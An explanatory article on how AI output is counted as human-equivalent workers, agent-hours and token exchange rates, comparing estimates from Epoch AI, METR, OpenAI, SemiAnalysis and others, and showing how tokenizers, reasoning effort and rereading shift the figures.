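# Human-equivalent workers and labor hours as units of AI output

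## What does it mean to count AI output in workers or hours?

AI companies, economists and forecasters often express the work that AI systems do, or could do, as a number of human workers or working hours. There is no standard method for calculating these numbers. Some are based on computer chips, others on how long a program ran, and others on a guess at how long a person would have taken to do the same job, but the results have similar names.

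Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, estimated that companies like OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put AI use in the company's research organization at 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to picture the AI of about 2027 as 50 million people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

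None of the three figures measures how much work people no longer have to do because of AI, though all three sound like headcounts. Epoch AI's number describes what a stock of chips could do given enough suitable tasks. OpenAI's is how long its agents ran, expressed in eight-hour days. Amodei's 50 million is a round number for a thought experiment about future systems that outdo Nobel laureates in most fields.

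### The terms

The systems behind these numbers are language models, which read and write text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. *Inference* means running a trained model to do work. Estimates from hardware start with the number of chips a company sets aside for inference. For a given model, each token takes a roughly known amount of computation, so the number of chips can be used to estimate how many tokens they could produce in a day.

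An *agent* is a model with a task and the tools to act on it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues contrast agents with chatbots in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent can take on a job of many steps, inspecting files, running commands and creating or changing documents along the way. This matters for counting because nobody would log a chatbot's four-second reply as labor, but an agent may run for hours, and its running time starts to look like a shift. A *copy* is one running instance of a model. Companies run many copies of the same model at once, and an agent can start other agents to do parts of its job, so one person's request may put a dozen copies to work.

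A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is the work of one full-time employee, here 8 hours a day or about 2,080 hours a year. A *human-equivalent hour* is the amount of AI output that a specified person would need one hour to produce. The count depends on who that person is. Johnston and colleagues size requests by the hours an experienced human would need, and OpenAI defines its "research intern" partly by tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same job would count as more hours if it were measured against a newcomer, even though the AI had done nothing more. The unit is undefined for work that no person could do.

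Converting between hours and workers requires a time period, because hours are an amount of work and a worker is a rate. For example, 2,080 human-equivalent hours equal one worker for a year or 260 workers for an eight-hour day. An agent running day and night logs 24 *agent-hours*, or three *agent-workdays*, per calendar day, regardless of how much it produces.

### Four quantities, one vocabulary

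*Capacity* is the number of workers that a stock of chips could supply. It depends on the hardware and the model, and it stays the same even if half the chips are idle. Epoch AI restricts its estimate to tasks that AI can already do. It warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people do many things that current models cannot do with any amount of computing. People who repeat the phrase "7 million digital workers" tend to omit that restriction.

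*Running time*, in agent-hours, is the easiest quantity to collect because software logs it automatically, but it is also easy to misread. An agent that makes no progress for three hours still adds three hours to the total, and a faster model that finishes the same job in half the time lowers it. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists agent usage under "Inputs", apart from outputs such as code changes and experiments. That classification seems right. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reported the newer figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, also cautions that running time measures activity and reveals little on its own about quality.

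*Replaced labor* is the number of hours a person would have needed to produce the same output. Nobody observes those hours, so someone has to estimate them. The estimate can be used to measure the size of a single task or to weight the tasks in an index. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by human working time in its measure of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude leads.

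Here "hours" means the time a person would need for a task, not the time the AI runs, and this causes confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a finding that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". The finding comes from METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI models can complete. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Sixteen hours is therefore how long the task would take a person, though the quoted wording sounds like the model's own working time. The model might need one hour or thirty.

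"Replaced" also overstates what happened, because often no person would have done the work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay on what AI lets businesses do, presents this as a benefit because a company can fix a process that once required too much specialist time. Suppose an agent does such a job, which would have taken a specialist 40 hours. The count goes up by 40 human-equivalent hours, but no specialist's time has been freed. The result may be valuable, but it may also be worth less than 40 hours of a specialist's pay, which would explain why the company had never paid for it.

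*Net labor saved* comes closest to what an employer would notice. It is *accepted hours*, meaning human-equivalent hours for output good enough to use, minus the time people spend briefing, steering and checking the AI. That time is rarely zero on long tasks. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour class.

### One episode, counted four ways

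Suppose an agent runs for 10 hours on a set of tasks that would take a person 6 hours. The person who assigned the tasks spends 1.5 hours briefing the agent and checking its work, accepts output worth 4 of those 6 hours, and discards the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Hours | In 8-hour workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | time the agent ran | 10 | 1.25 |
| Human-equivalent hours | time a person would need for all the tasks | 6 | 0.75 |
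| Accepted hours | the usable part of those 6 hours | 4 | 0.5 |
| Net hours saved | 4 − 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.31 |

The last row follows from the person's own hours. Without the agent, the tasks take 6 hours. With it, the person spends 1.5 hours briefing and checking and 2 hours redoing the rejected part. The total is 3.5 hours, which saves the person 2.5 hours.

A company could truthfully report this episode as one and a quarter agent-workdays or as a saving of just under a third of a workday, figures that differ by a factor of four.

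The four measures can also change independently. If the agent runs on hardware that is twice as fast, running time falls to 5 agent-hours while the other three rows stay the same. If the person instead has two agents do the same tasks and keeps the better result for each, running time doubles to 20 agent-hours. Accepted hours might rise from 4 to 5, but if comparing the two sets of results adds an hour of checking, the net saving is still 2.5 hours. A chart of agent-hours would show the use of AI doubling, even though the person saved no more time than before.

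The table omits capacity because it depends on the chips, not the episode. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 such agents around the clock. Each agent could complete 2.4 of these ten-hour episodes a day, producing 14.4 human-equivalent hours of output, or the work of 1.8 people at 8 hours each. The company therefore has 1,800 digital workers, or 1,200 if it counts only accepted output. Each agent also needs 3.6 hours of briefing and checking a day, which keeps 450 people busy full time across the fleet. Subtracting them from the 1,200 leaves a net gain of 750 workers, and even that requires the company to find 2,400 such sets of tasks every day.

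### Why people use the unit

People probably count AI output in workers or hours mostly because those units are familiar. OpenAI's models produce trillions of tokens a day, but hardly anyone has a feel for how much work a trillion tokens amounts to, while most managers have some idea of what ten people get done in a month.

Economists have a further reason, which is that their models of growth already contain a place for labor. Epoch AI sets out the argument. If the supply of labor limits growth, then the human population is a hard constraint, because it cannot double every year. The number of AI chips can. So if AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it. In the simplest version, total labor is

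L = H + D

where H is the number of human workers and D the number of digital ones. Nearly everything depends on the plus sign. It treats a digital worker as able to step into any job that a person holds, so that one more unit of D is always worth as much as one more unit of H. While AI can do only some of the tasks in an economy, extra digital workers pile up on those tasks and the remaining ones still wait for people. Epoch AI is open about this: it treats the number of digital workers and AI's distance from full substitution as separate questions, and its 7 million answers only the former.

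The unit also lets people compare AI with an existing workforce, and how large the AI number seems depends heavily on which workforce they choose. Epoch AI compares its 7 million digital workers with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. It also compares them with the staff of the leading AI companies, on the order of 10,000 people. That comparison makes 7 million look enormous and raises the possibility that digital workers could speed up AI research considerably. But the world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger than 7 million, and compared with it the digital workers look too few to drive explosive growth. Each comparison assumes that the AI can do the work of the people it is compared with, an assumption that is disputed for AI researchers in particular.

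Amodei uses the headcount differently, asking what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. This conveys the scale of a possible danger quickly, which no figure in tokens would do. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since the "geniuses" might have motives ranging from complete obedience to something quite alien. The headcount also hides the fact that copies of one model start out identical, unlike the citizens of a real country.

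### Where the idea came from

The earliest estimates divided a stock of computing power by the amount a human brain was thought to need. Once language models could do useful work, forecasters began to count copies instead. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) predicted that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 0.4 million to 10 million. In the same year Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run some 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could match people generally, and Amodei introduced the country of geniuses in *Machines of Loving Grace*. All of these were estimates of capacity, and most concerned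 systems that did not yet exist. By 2026 the companies were using agents in their own research and could publish figures from that use, so published numbers began to include running time as well. Estimating capacity, unlike logging an agent's hours, requires a theory of how its work compares with a person's. For a language model, the comparison usually begins with a rate for converting tokens into hours.

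## How many tokens make an hour of human work?

A *token exchange rate* is the number of tokens counted as one hour of human work. Some forecasters estimate how much language a person reads, writes or thinks in an hour and convert the words into tokens, which gives a *language rate*. Others take a task that a person needs an hour for and look up how many tokens a model uses to do it, which gives a *task rate*. Published figures for an eight-hour day range from about 33,000 tokens to more than a billion, so dividing a company's token output by one of them to get a number of workers gives a result that depends largely on the figure chosen.

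### Rates of language and thought

The most literal rates come from how fast people type and read. People type about 52 words a minute on average. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 69 tokens a minute, or about 1.2 a second, and about 33,000 in eight hours of nonstop typing. People read faster, at about 238 words a minute, which is 5.3 tokens a second, or 152,000 in eight hours.

Typing and reading leave out thinking, which is the larger part of many jobs. Language models do much of their thinking in *reasoning tokens*, which they write while working towards an answer and which users often never see. The closest human counterpart is inner speech, so most forecasters have used that. Aschenbrenner put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in eight hours. Gilmore's "thought-hour", another unit of this kind, is 10,000 tokens, which makes 80,000 a day. Epoch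 AI starts from a thinking speed of 380 words a minute:

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens a day

Davidson used 10 tokens a second, or 288,000 a day, as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, thinks and says. (In an interview Davidson gave the figure as 10 words a second, which would come to 384,000. At this level of precision the slip hardly matters.)

These estimates all lie within roughly a factor of ten of one another. That is closer than one might expect, since nobody can count the words in another person's thoughts. Plenty of thinking also involves no words. For example, an engineer can study a drawing for ten minutes and find the flaw while barely forming a sentence.

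The more serious weakness is that a language rate describes only the person and doesn't account for the quality of the model's output, so 240,000 tokens of nonsense would count as a full day's work. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own calculation, which divides the output of GPT-5, the OpenAI model it studied, by 240,000. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, which may not be true.

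### Tokens spent on finished tasks

A task rate avoids that assumption by starting from work the model has done. Epoch AI took its rate from METR's tests, in which models attempt software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human programmer an hour, such as debugging a program. At that rate, an eight-hour workday equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the 240,000 that Epoch AI calculated from thinking speed.

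That multiple measures how wordy the model is compared with a person's inner speech, and it depends on the task. It can fall below one, as when GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. This is one reason Epoch AI blended the two rates rather than relying on METR's software tasks alone. Its figure of 7 million digital workers comes from that blend.

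METR (2026), in a note on ways of measuring what agents can do, supplies the mathematics for stating a task rate exactly. It describes every agent and every person by a curve that relates the score they reach on a task to what they spend, in money, time or tokens. Read in the other direction, the curve gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score. If A(q) is the number of tokens a model needs to reach quality q, and H(q) the number of hours a person needs for the same quality, the exchange rate is

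r(q) = A(q) ÷ H(q)

If a model needs 600,000 tokens to match what a person does in two hours, it uses 300,000 tokens per hour of human work at that quality.

The rate may differ at another level of quality. METR points out that a ratio of this kind is the same at every score only if stretching the agents' curve of score against spending by a fixed factor along the spending axis gives the people's curve. Its author thinks this isn't true of most tasks today, because agents gain quickly from a small budget and then level off, while people keep improving. A model might therefore produce a passable result at 100,000 tokens per human hour and a good one at 2 million, but never an excellent one, in which case there is no exchange rate for excellent work.

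Failed attempts also raise the rate. The METR note cites a simple correction, dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a model uses 500,000 tokens per attempt at an hour-long task and succeeds half the time, each solved task takes a million tokens on average, provided somebody can tell which attempts worked.

The measured number of tokens per task also depends on the limit that testers set. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens, compared with the published limit of 64,000 that they used as a reference. Scores kept rising well past the usual limit, as they did on benchmarks of mathematics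 and command-line work. If an evaluator stops every attempt at 64,000 tokens, an average calculated from the successes will underestimate the tokens needed per task, because it leaves out the successes that would have taken more.

METR's own limits are far higher. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's time horizon was about 2.7 hours. Dividing 5 million tokens by 2.7 hours gives 1.9 million an hour, or about 15 million for a workday, which is above Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. This calculation is very loose, since 5 million is a budget level and many attempts would have needed fewer tokens. METR also warns against comparing token counts between models, because their interfaces and the software around them differ. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action partly because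 its interface had no setting to request several candidate replies at once.

### A dispute over the cost of a workday

In 2026, an online discussion of how much electricity AI labor might one day need centered on how many tokens equal one human workday. The engineer who started it assumed about 140 million, with a range of roughly 40 million to 1.3 billion. A commenter replied that real spending on AI agents implied far fewer, between 7 and 30 million.

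The evidence came from *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. The paper lists jobs that the firm's analysts gave to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, such as converting spreadsheets into dashboards, building financial models and analyzing company earnings. For each job, it gives the token bill and the cost of having staff do the work. From these examples, the commenter estimated by eye that eight hours of analyst work would cost $7 to $30 in tokens. At the firm's average price of $0.99 per million tokens, that is about 7 to 30 million tokens.

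The engineer largely accepted the correction and moved the central estimate to around 10 million tokens, but kept a tail reaching about 100 million. The tail seems justified, because work that depends on judgment or a lot of context could take many more tokens per human hour, and there is little data on it yet. Companies have handed routine analysis to agents first because it is easy to divide into steps and easy to check. The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, since it rests on what the labor "would have cost".

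Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month. At 15 million tokens a workday, that would equal more than 300 days of analyst work per employee each month. But the figure measures consumption and is not an exchange rate between tokens and labor, because it includes tokens the agents used on failed attempts and on jobs that nobody would have given to a person. Some staff also skew the average by using over 100 billion tokens a month.

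### Which tokens are in the count?

Opus 4.7's list price was $5 per million tokens of input, the text a model reads, and $25 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. The average of $0.99 is much lower because most of the tokens an agent uses are text it re-reads. In each round of work, the model reads the history of the job so far, writes a short instruction, such as a command to run, and receives the result, which joins the history for the next round.

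Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 200 of them written by the model, and the model rereads the whole history every round. Over 25 rounds, it reads 600,000 tokens and writes 5,000. Over 50 rounds, it reads 2.45 million and writes 10,000. Doubling the length of the job doubles the output but roughly quadruples the input, until the software starts replacing old history with summaries. An eight-hour job can therefore cost far more than eight one-hour jobs. Epoch AI multiplies an hourly rate by eight to get a daily figure, which may be too low if that rate includes input.

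Providers keep the processed form of text that a model has recently read, in a *cache*, and charge much less for reading it again. For Opus 4.7 the price of cached input was $0.50 per million tokens. Nishball and colleagues found about 300 input tokens for every output token in their firm's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with more than 90% of the input coming from the cache. Their average price follows from these numbers. With 91% of input cached, every 301 tokens consist of 273 at the cached price, 27 at the full input price and one at the output price:

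(273 × $0.50 + 27 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $0.99 per million

If the same ratio holds for the analyst work, a day of 7 to 30 million tokens contains about 23,000 to 100,000 tokens of output. That is no more than a person could type or think in a day at the language rates above, so most of the large apparent gap between the agent and the analyst comes from the agent rereading its own notes.

Other measurements show the same imbalance. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a coding agent working without a file of project instructions used an average of 353,000 input tokens per task, of which 329,000 came from the cache, and wrote about 5,700. Someone could report the task's size as 5,700 tokens, as 30,000 without the cached part, or as 359,000 in total. The imbalance can be even larger in automated research. The system in *AIM* (2026), which manages research ideas for AI agents, read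 370 million tokens per run on one task and wrote 1 million. The amount read can also vary greatly with a system's design. On another task, AIM read 372 million tokens, while AIRA-MCTS, a competing system, read 0.9 million.

Epoch AI prices all of GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens as output, at $10 per million, which gives $1 to $10 for an hour of human work. If some of those tokens were input, the cost would be lower, and Epoch AI's task rate would not be comparable with a count of the tokens that GPT-5 generates.

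### The rates side by side

| Basis | Rate as given | Tokens per 8-hour day | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 a second | 33,000 | written |
| Aschenbrenner, inner monologue | 100 a minute | 48,000 | thought |
| Gilmore, thought-hour | 10,000 an hour | 80,000 | thought |
| Reading | 5.3 a second | 152,000 | read once |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 380 words a minute | 240,000 | thought |
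| Davidson | 10 a second | 288,000 | written, thought and spoken |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on METR tasks | 100,000 to 1 million an hour | 800,000 to 8 million | priced as output |
| Analyst work, commenter's estimate | $7 to $30 a day | 7 to 30 million | input, cached input and output |
| Analyst work, output only | 1 in 301 of the tokens above | 23,000 to 100,000 | output |
| Engineer's first estimate | 40 million to 1.3 billion a day | 40 million to 1.3 billion | input and output, not separated |
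| Engineer's revised estimate | about 10 million a day | about 10 million | input, cached input and output |

Without the engineer's first estimate, the figures range from 23,000 to 30 million tokens, a factor of about 1,300. Including it raises that factor to more than 50,000.

Part of the difference comes from how tokens are counted. The two rows for analyst work describe the same jobs but differ by a factor of 300. The rest comes from what each method measures. A language rate is the amount of language that passes through a person in a day, while a task rate is the number of tokens a particular model needs to get the job done. A person who has read a contract remembers roughly what was in it, while an agent may process the whole text again at every step. Models also write out their failed attempts, which adds to the count. Much of an expert's work never becomes language, so it adds nothing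 to a language rate. The two methods would agree only if a model needed exactly one token for each token of human thought.

### How steady is a task rate?

Converting tokens into hours makes most sense if tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by having eight models attempt each of 500 real software problems four times. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer.

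Longer tasks used more tokens on average, but the link was weak. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Some of this scatter may come from the experts' ratings, since they sorted tasks into broad time bands and could have misjudged them.

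Token use also varied when the same model repeated the same task. Of the four runs on each problem, the longest typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving in the runs that used more tokens, where agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Token use also differed between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, each using on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

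A task rate is therefore an average for one model on one kind of work. It may be accurate enough for ten thousand software tasks, where those that use more tokens than expected offset those that use fewer, but it is a poor estimate for any single task. It also goes out of date when the model does. Only three of the 500 problems were rated at more than four hours, so the study offers almost no evidence about jobs that take a whole day.

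### Counting the brain's operations

The oldest method divides the available computing power by the amount needed to match a human brain, without counting tokens. The usual source for that amount is a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, which reviewed several ways of estimating it. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

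Epoch AI works through an example. It estimates that OpenAI's chips for inference can perform about 10^25 operations a day. A brain running at 10^15 a second performs about 10^20 in a day, so the chips match roughly 100,000 brains. (Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

The brain figure can also be converted into tokens. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 2.9 × 10^19 operations in eight hours. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations to generate a token, so the same amount of computation would generate about 50 to 290 million GPT-5 tokens. GPT-5 completes a day's worth of METR's software tasks with perhaps a tenth as many tokens or fewer. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is more efficient than a brain in general, because the brain figure also covers seeing,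 moving a body and learning, whether or not the job requires them.

This method is much more uncertain than the other two. Carlsmith thought there was a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second, but that limit is a million times the central figure. Better neuroscience could improve estimates of how much computation would be enough with ideal software, but it would not determine how much an actual AI system will use.

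### Choosing a rate

Language rates suit questions about speed, such as how long a model would take to read a company's archive compared with a person. They are also useful in thought experiments about future systems, where no task data can exist yet and a forecaster may assume that one token does the work of one token of human thought. Steinhardt, Davidson and Aschenbrenner had little other evidence to use.

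For a system in use today, a task rate is better than a brain estimate because it is based on work the model has done. Anyone citing the rate should also give the model's name, the kind of task, the success rate and which tokens the rate includes. Brain estimates are useful mainly for long-range forecasts about AI that may not resemble language models or use tokens at all.

Any rate a forecaster picks has to count the same kinds of tokens as the total being divided by it. If the total covers only the tokens a company's models generate, but the rate is 15 million tokens a day of mostly cached input, the resulting number of workers could be 300 times too small. Leaving input out of both figures also introduces some error, because processing new input takes up chip time that could otherwise be used to generate output.

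## Why does the number of tokens per task keep changing?

Token exchange rates go out of date because tokens measure text, and a model can read and write very different amounts of text while doing the same job. One way to write the total for a single task is

T = n × s × (I + R + A)

where n is the number of attempts or agents that work on the task, I is the number of words each one reads, R the number it writes while reasoning, A the number in its answer, and s the number of tokens per word. The person who assigned the task usually wants A, once. Everything else in the formula can double or halve when a company changes its model, settings or software, and the changes can pull in opposite directions.

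### Reasoning and effort settings

On hard questions, R is often much larger than A. A reasoning model may try an approach, check it and start again several times before it answers. *PhySense* (2025), a test of physics reasoning, found that such models wrote around 10,000 tokens per problem, ten times as many as non-reasoning models. Human physicists needed about 100, though that figure presumably covers only what they wrote down.

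Users can often set how much a model reasons, from "low" to "max" effort. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort settings on the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. The model wrote 13.1 million tokens in total and scored 58 at low effort. It wrote 143.7 million and scored 66 at max effort. A count of workers based on output tokens would be about eleven times higher at max effort than at low effort, while the score was eight points higher.

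A higher effort setting can also make results worse. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next setting up on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents.

### Attempts, subagents and rereading

If software runs a task four times and keeps the best result, it uses about four times as many tokens. Splitting a job among subagents can raise or lower the total, because each subagent has to read a briefing but has a shorter history to reread.

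Suppose a job starts with a 10,000-token briefing and every round of work adds 2,000 tokens to the history. One agent that works for 50 rounds and rereads everything each time reads 2.95 million tokens. Five subagents that get the same briefing and work for 10 rounds each read a total of 950,000 tokens, plus whatever the lead agent reads to combine their results.

Models also differ in how many rounds they take. On GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 rounds per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If each round added 2,000 tokens and there was no briefing, Astra would read 552,000 tokens per task and Fable would read 3.54 million, about six times as many. Some of the extra rounds may be useful, since Astra did slightly worse on these tasks than its predecessor,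 which took 45 rounds.

Most of the reread tokens come from the cache, and some published counts leave them out. Artificial Analysis calculates "tokens per task" by dividing a model's output tokens by the number of tasks, and reports cached input separately. When Anthropic lowered the price of cached input for Fable 5.1 from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, Artificial Analysis found that the cut saved about $1.40 per task. At 75 cents saved per million, the model was reading roughly 1.9 million cached tokens on an average task, which "tokens per task" doesn't include.

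### The same text, split differently

A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens, so it determines s. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, and Anthropic warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6.

Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, measured the change at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter keeps its own token count for every request, using four ordinary characters per token for all models. For users who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, Summerville compared the provider's count with OpenRouter's before and after the switch, over more than a million requests. Relative to OpenRouter's count, the provider counted 32% to 45% more tokens in prompts after the switch.

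The effect depends on the language. A test summarized by daily.dev, a site for software developers, found 29% to 47% more tokens for English and code but only about 1% more for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A company working in English could use a third more tokens for the same work, while one working in Japanese would see almost no change.

The upgrade also changed how much the model wrote. In OpenRouter's fixed units, the typical response to a prompt of under 2,000 tokens became 62% shorter, while responses to prompts of over 10,000 tokens became 13% to 30% longer. Anthropic had said Opus 4.7 reasons more at higher effort settings, especially late in an agent's run. A company therefore could not convert its Opus 4.6 token counts into Opus 4.7 counts with a single factor.

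### Training for longer or shorter reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers. If the reward doesn't depend on length, a model can learn to write as many tokens as help it answer correctly. If developers reduce the reward for each token used, the model learns to write less.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that penalizes tokens according to a problem's difficulty. The method cut a small DeepSeek model's output from 41,415 tokens per math problem to 23,671, while accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports a similar reduction, with a trained model matching QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, on 7,000 tokens instead of 14,000.

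Tokens per task rose with some recent releases and fell with others, which is evidence against forecasting a steady trend in either direction. At max effort, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10% to 30% more tokens than GPT-6 Sol, which it replaced after a week, and scored four points higher on the Intelligence Index. But GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

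### Reasoning that the user cannot see

Some providers hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, but still charge for the full text. Counting only the visible words therefore underestimates the number of tokens used.

Comparisons between models can be distorted when some providers don't report reasoning tokens. *ThermoQA* (2026), a benchmark of thermodynamics questions, counted these tokens only where a provider's interface exposed them. On the hardest questions, Claude Opus averaged 53,000 tokens, compared with under 3,000 for Gemini and Grok 4. The paper treats this as a roughly twentyfold cost advantage in exchange for six points of accuracy, but part of the gap could be reasoning that the interfaces didn't report.

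### How far apart are models with the same score?

Du and colleagues designed OckBench to answer this. They ran 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 problems in math, coding and science, and counted everything each model wrote, as far as the provider reported it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) made a similar comparison on a reasoning test called CogniLoad. The Intelligence Index offers another, since three leading models tied at 53 in September 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers. (Artificial Analysis had revised the index earlier that month, which is why Fable 5.1 has a lower score here than above.)

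| Test | Model and effort setting | Score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra, max | 53 | 27,000 |
| Intelligence Index | Gemini 4 Argon, high | 53 | 62,000 |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.1, max | 53 | 78,000 |
| OckBench | GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| OckBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| OckBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
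| OckBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| CogniLoad | o4-mini | 76% | 6,232 |
| CogniLoad | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 14,416 |

The 26-fold gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably overstates what a typical user would see. Du and colleagues deliberately chose the problems on which models' token counts varied most. The Intelligence Index's problems weren't chosen that way, and its gap is about threefold. Two models with equal averages also may not have solved the same problems.

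Differences between tokenizers account for little of this change. When Du and colleagues ran several common tokenizers over one model's output, the counts differed by at most 10%. Opus's new tokenizer makes the drop in its output look smaller than it was. Opus 4.7 used 3.8 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, but if each of its tokens covered about a quarter less text, as OpenRouter's data suggest, it wrote about five times less text.

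By November 2026, OpenAI's models scored highest at most levels of output token use. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the only model from another company that no rival beat on both score and token use.

### Two misleading headcounts

Suppose a company gives Claude Fable 5.1 10,000 tasks a day, each of which would take a person an hour, and the model writes 78,000 tokens per task, as it did on the Intelligence Index. An analyst sets the exchange rate at 78,000 tokens per hour of human work:

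780 million tokens ÷ 78,000 = 10,000 hours, or 1,250 workers at 8 hours each

The company then switches to GPT-6 Astra, which does the same tasks equally well with 27,000 tokens each. If the analyst keeps the old rate, the calculation becomes

270 million tokens ÷ 78,000 ≈ 3,460 hours, or about 430 workers

The company seems to have lost about two thirds of its digital workforce overnight, although it still completes 10,000 tasks a day. It also uses far less computing time per task if the two models need similar amounts of computation per token. A new rate of 27,000 tokens brings the count back to 1,250, but an outsider who sees only the company's token total cannot tell that the rate should change.

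Wasted reasoning produces the opposite error, making token counts overstate the work done. On 200 OckBench problems, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 43 right (21.5%). The largest model in the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 135 right (67.5%). By token count, the small model did more than four times as much work, but it used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer.

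*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in four small models on math benchmarks, where the most accurate model used the fewest tokens and the least accurate used the most. Raising one model's effort setting often improves its score, so the pattern doesn't always hold. But a total that adds tokens from several models may give the most weight to the least accurate one.

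### What published token volumes show

Technology companies often report total token volumes as a sign of growth. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that customers' software was using its models directly at a rate of 7 billion tokens a minute. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the rate at about 22 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion a quarter later, about 4.6 times the rate a year earlier.

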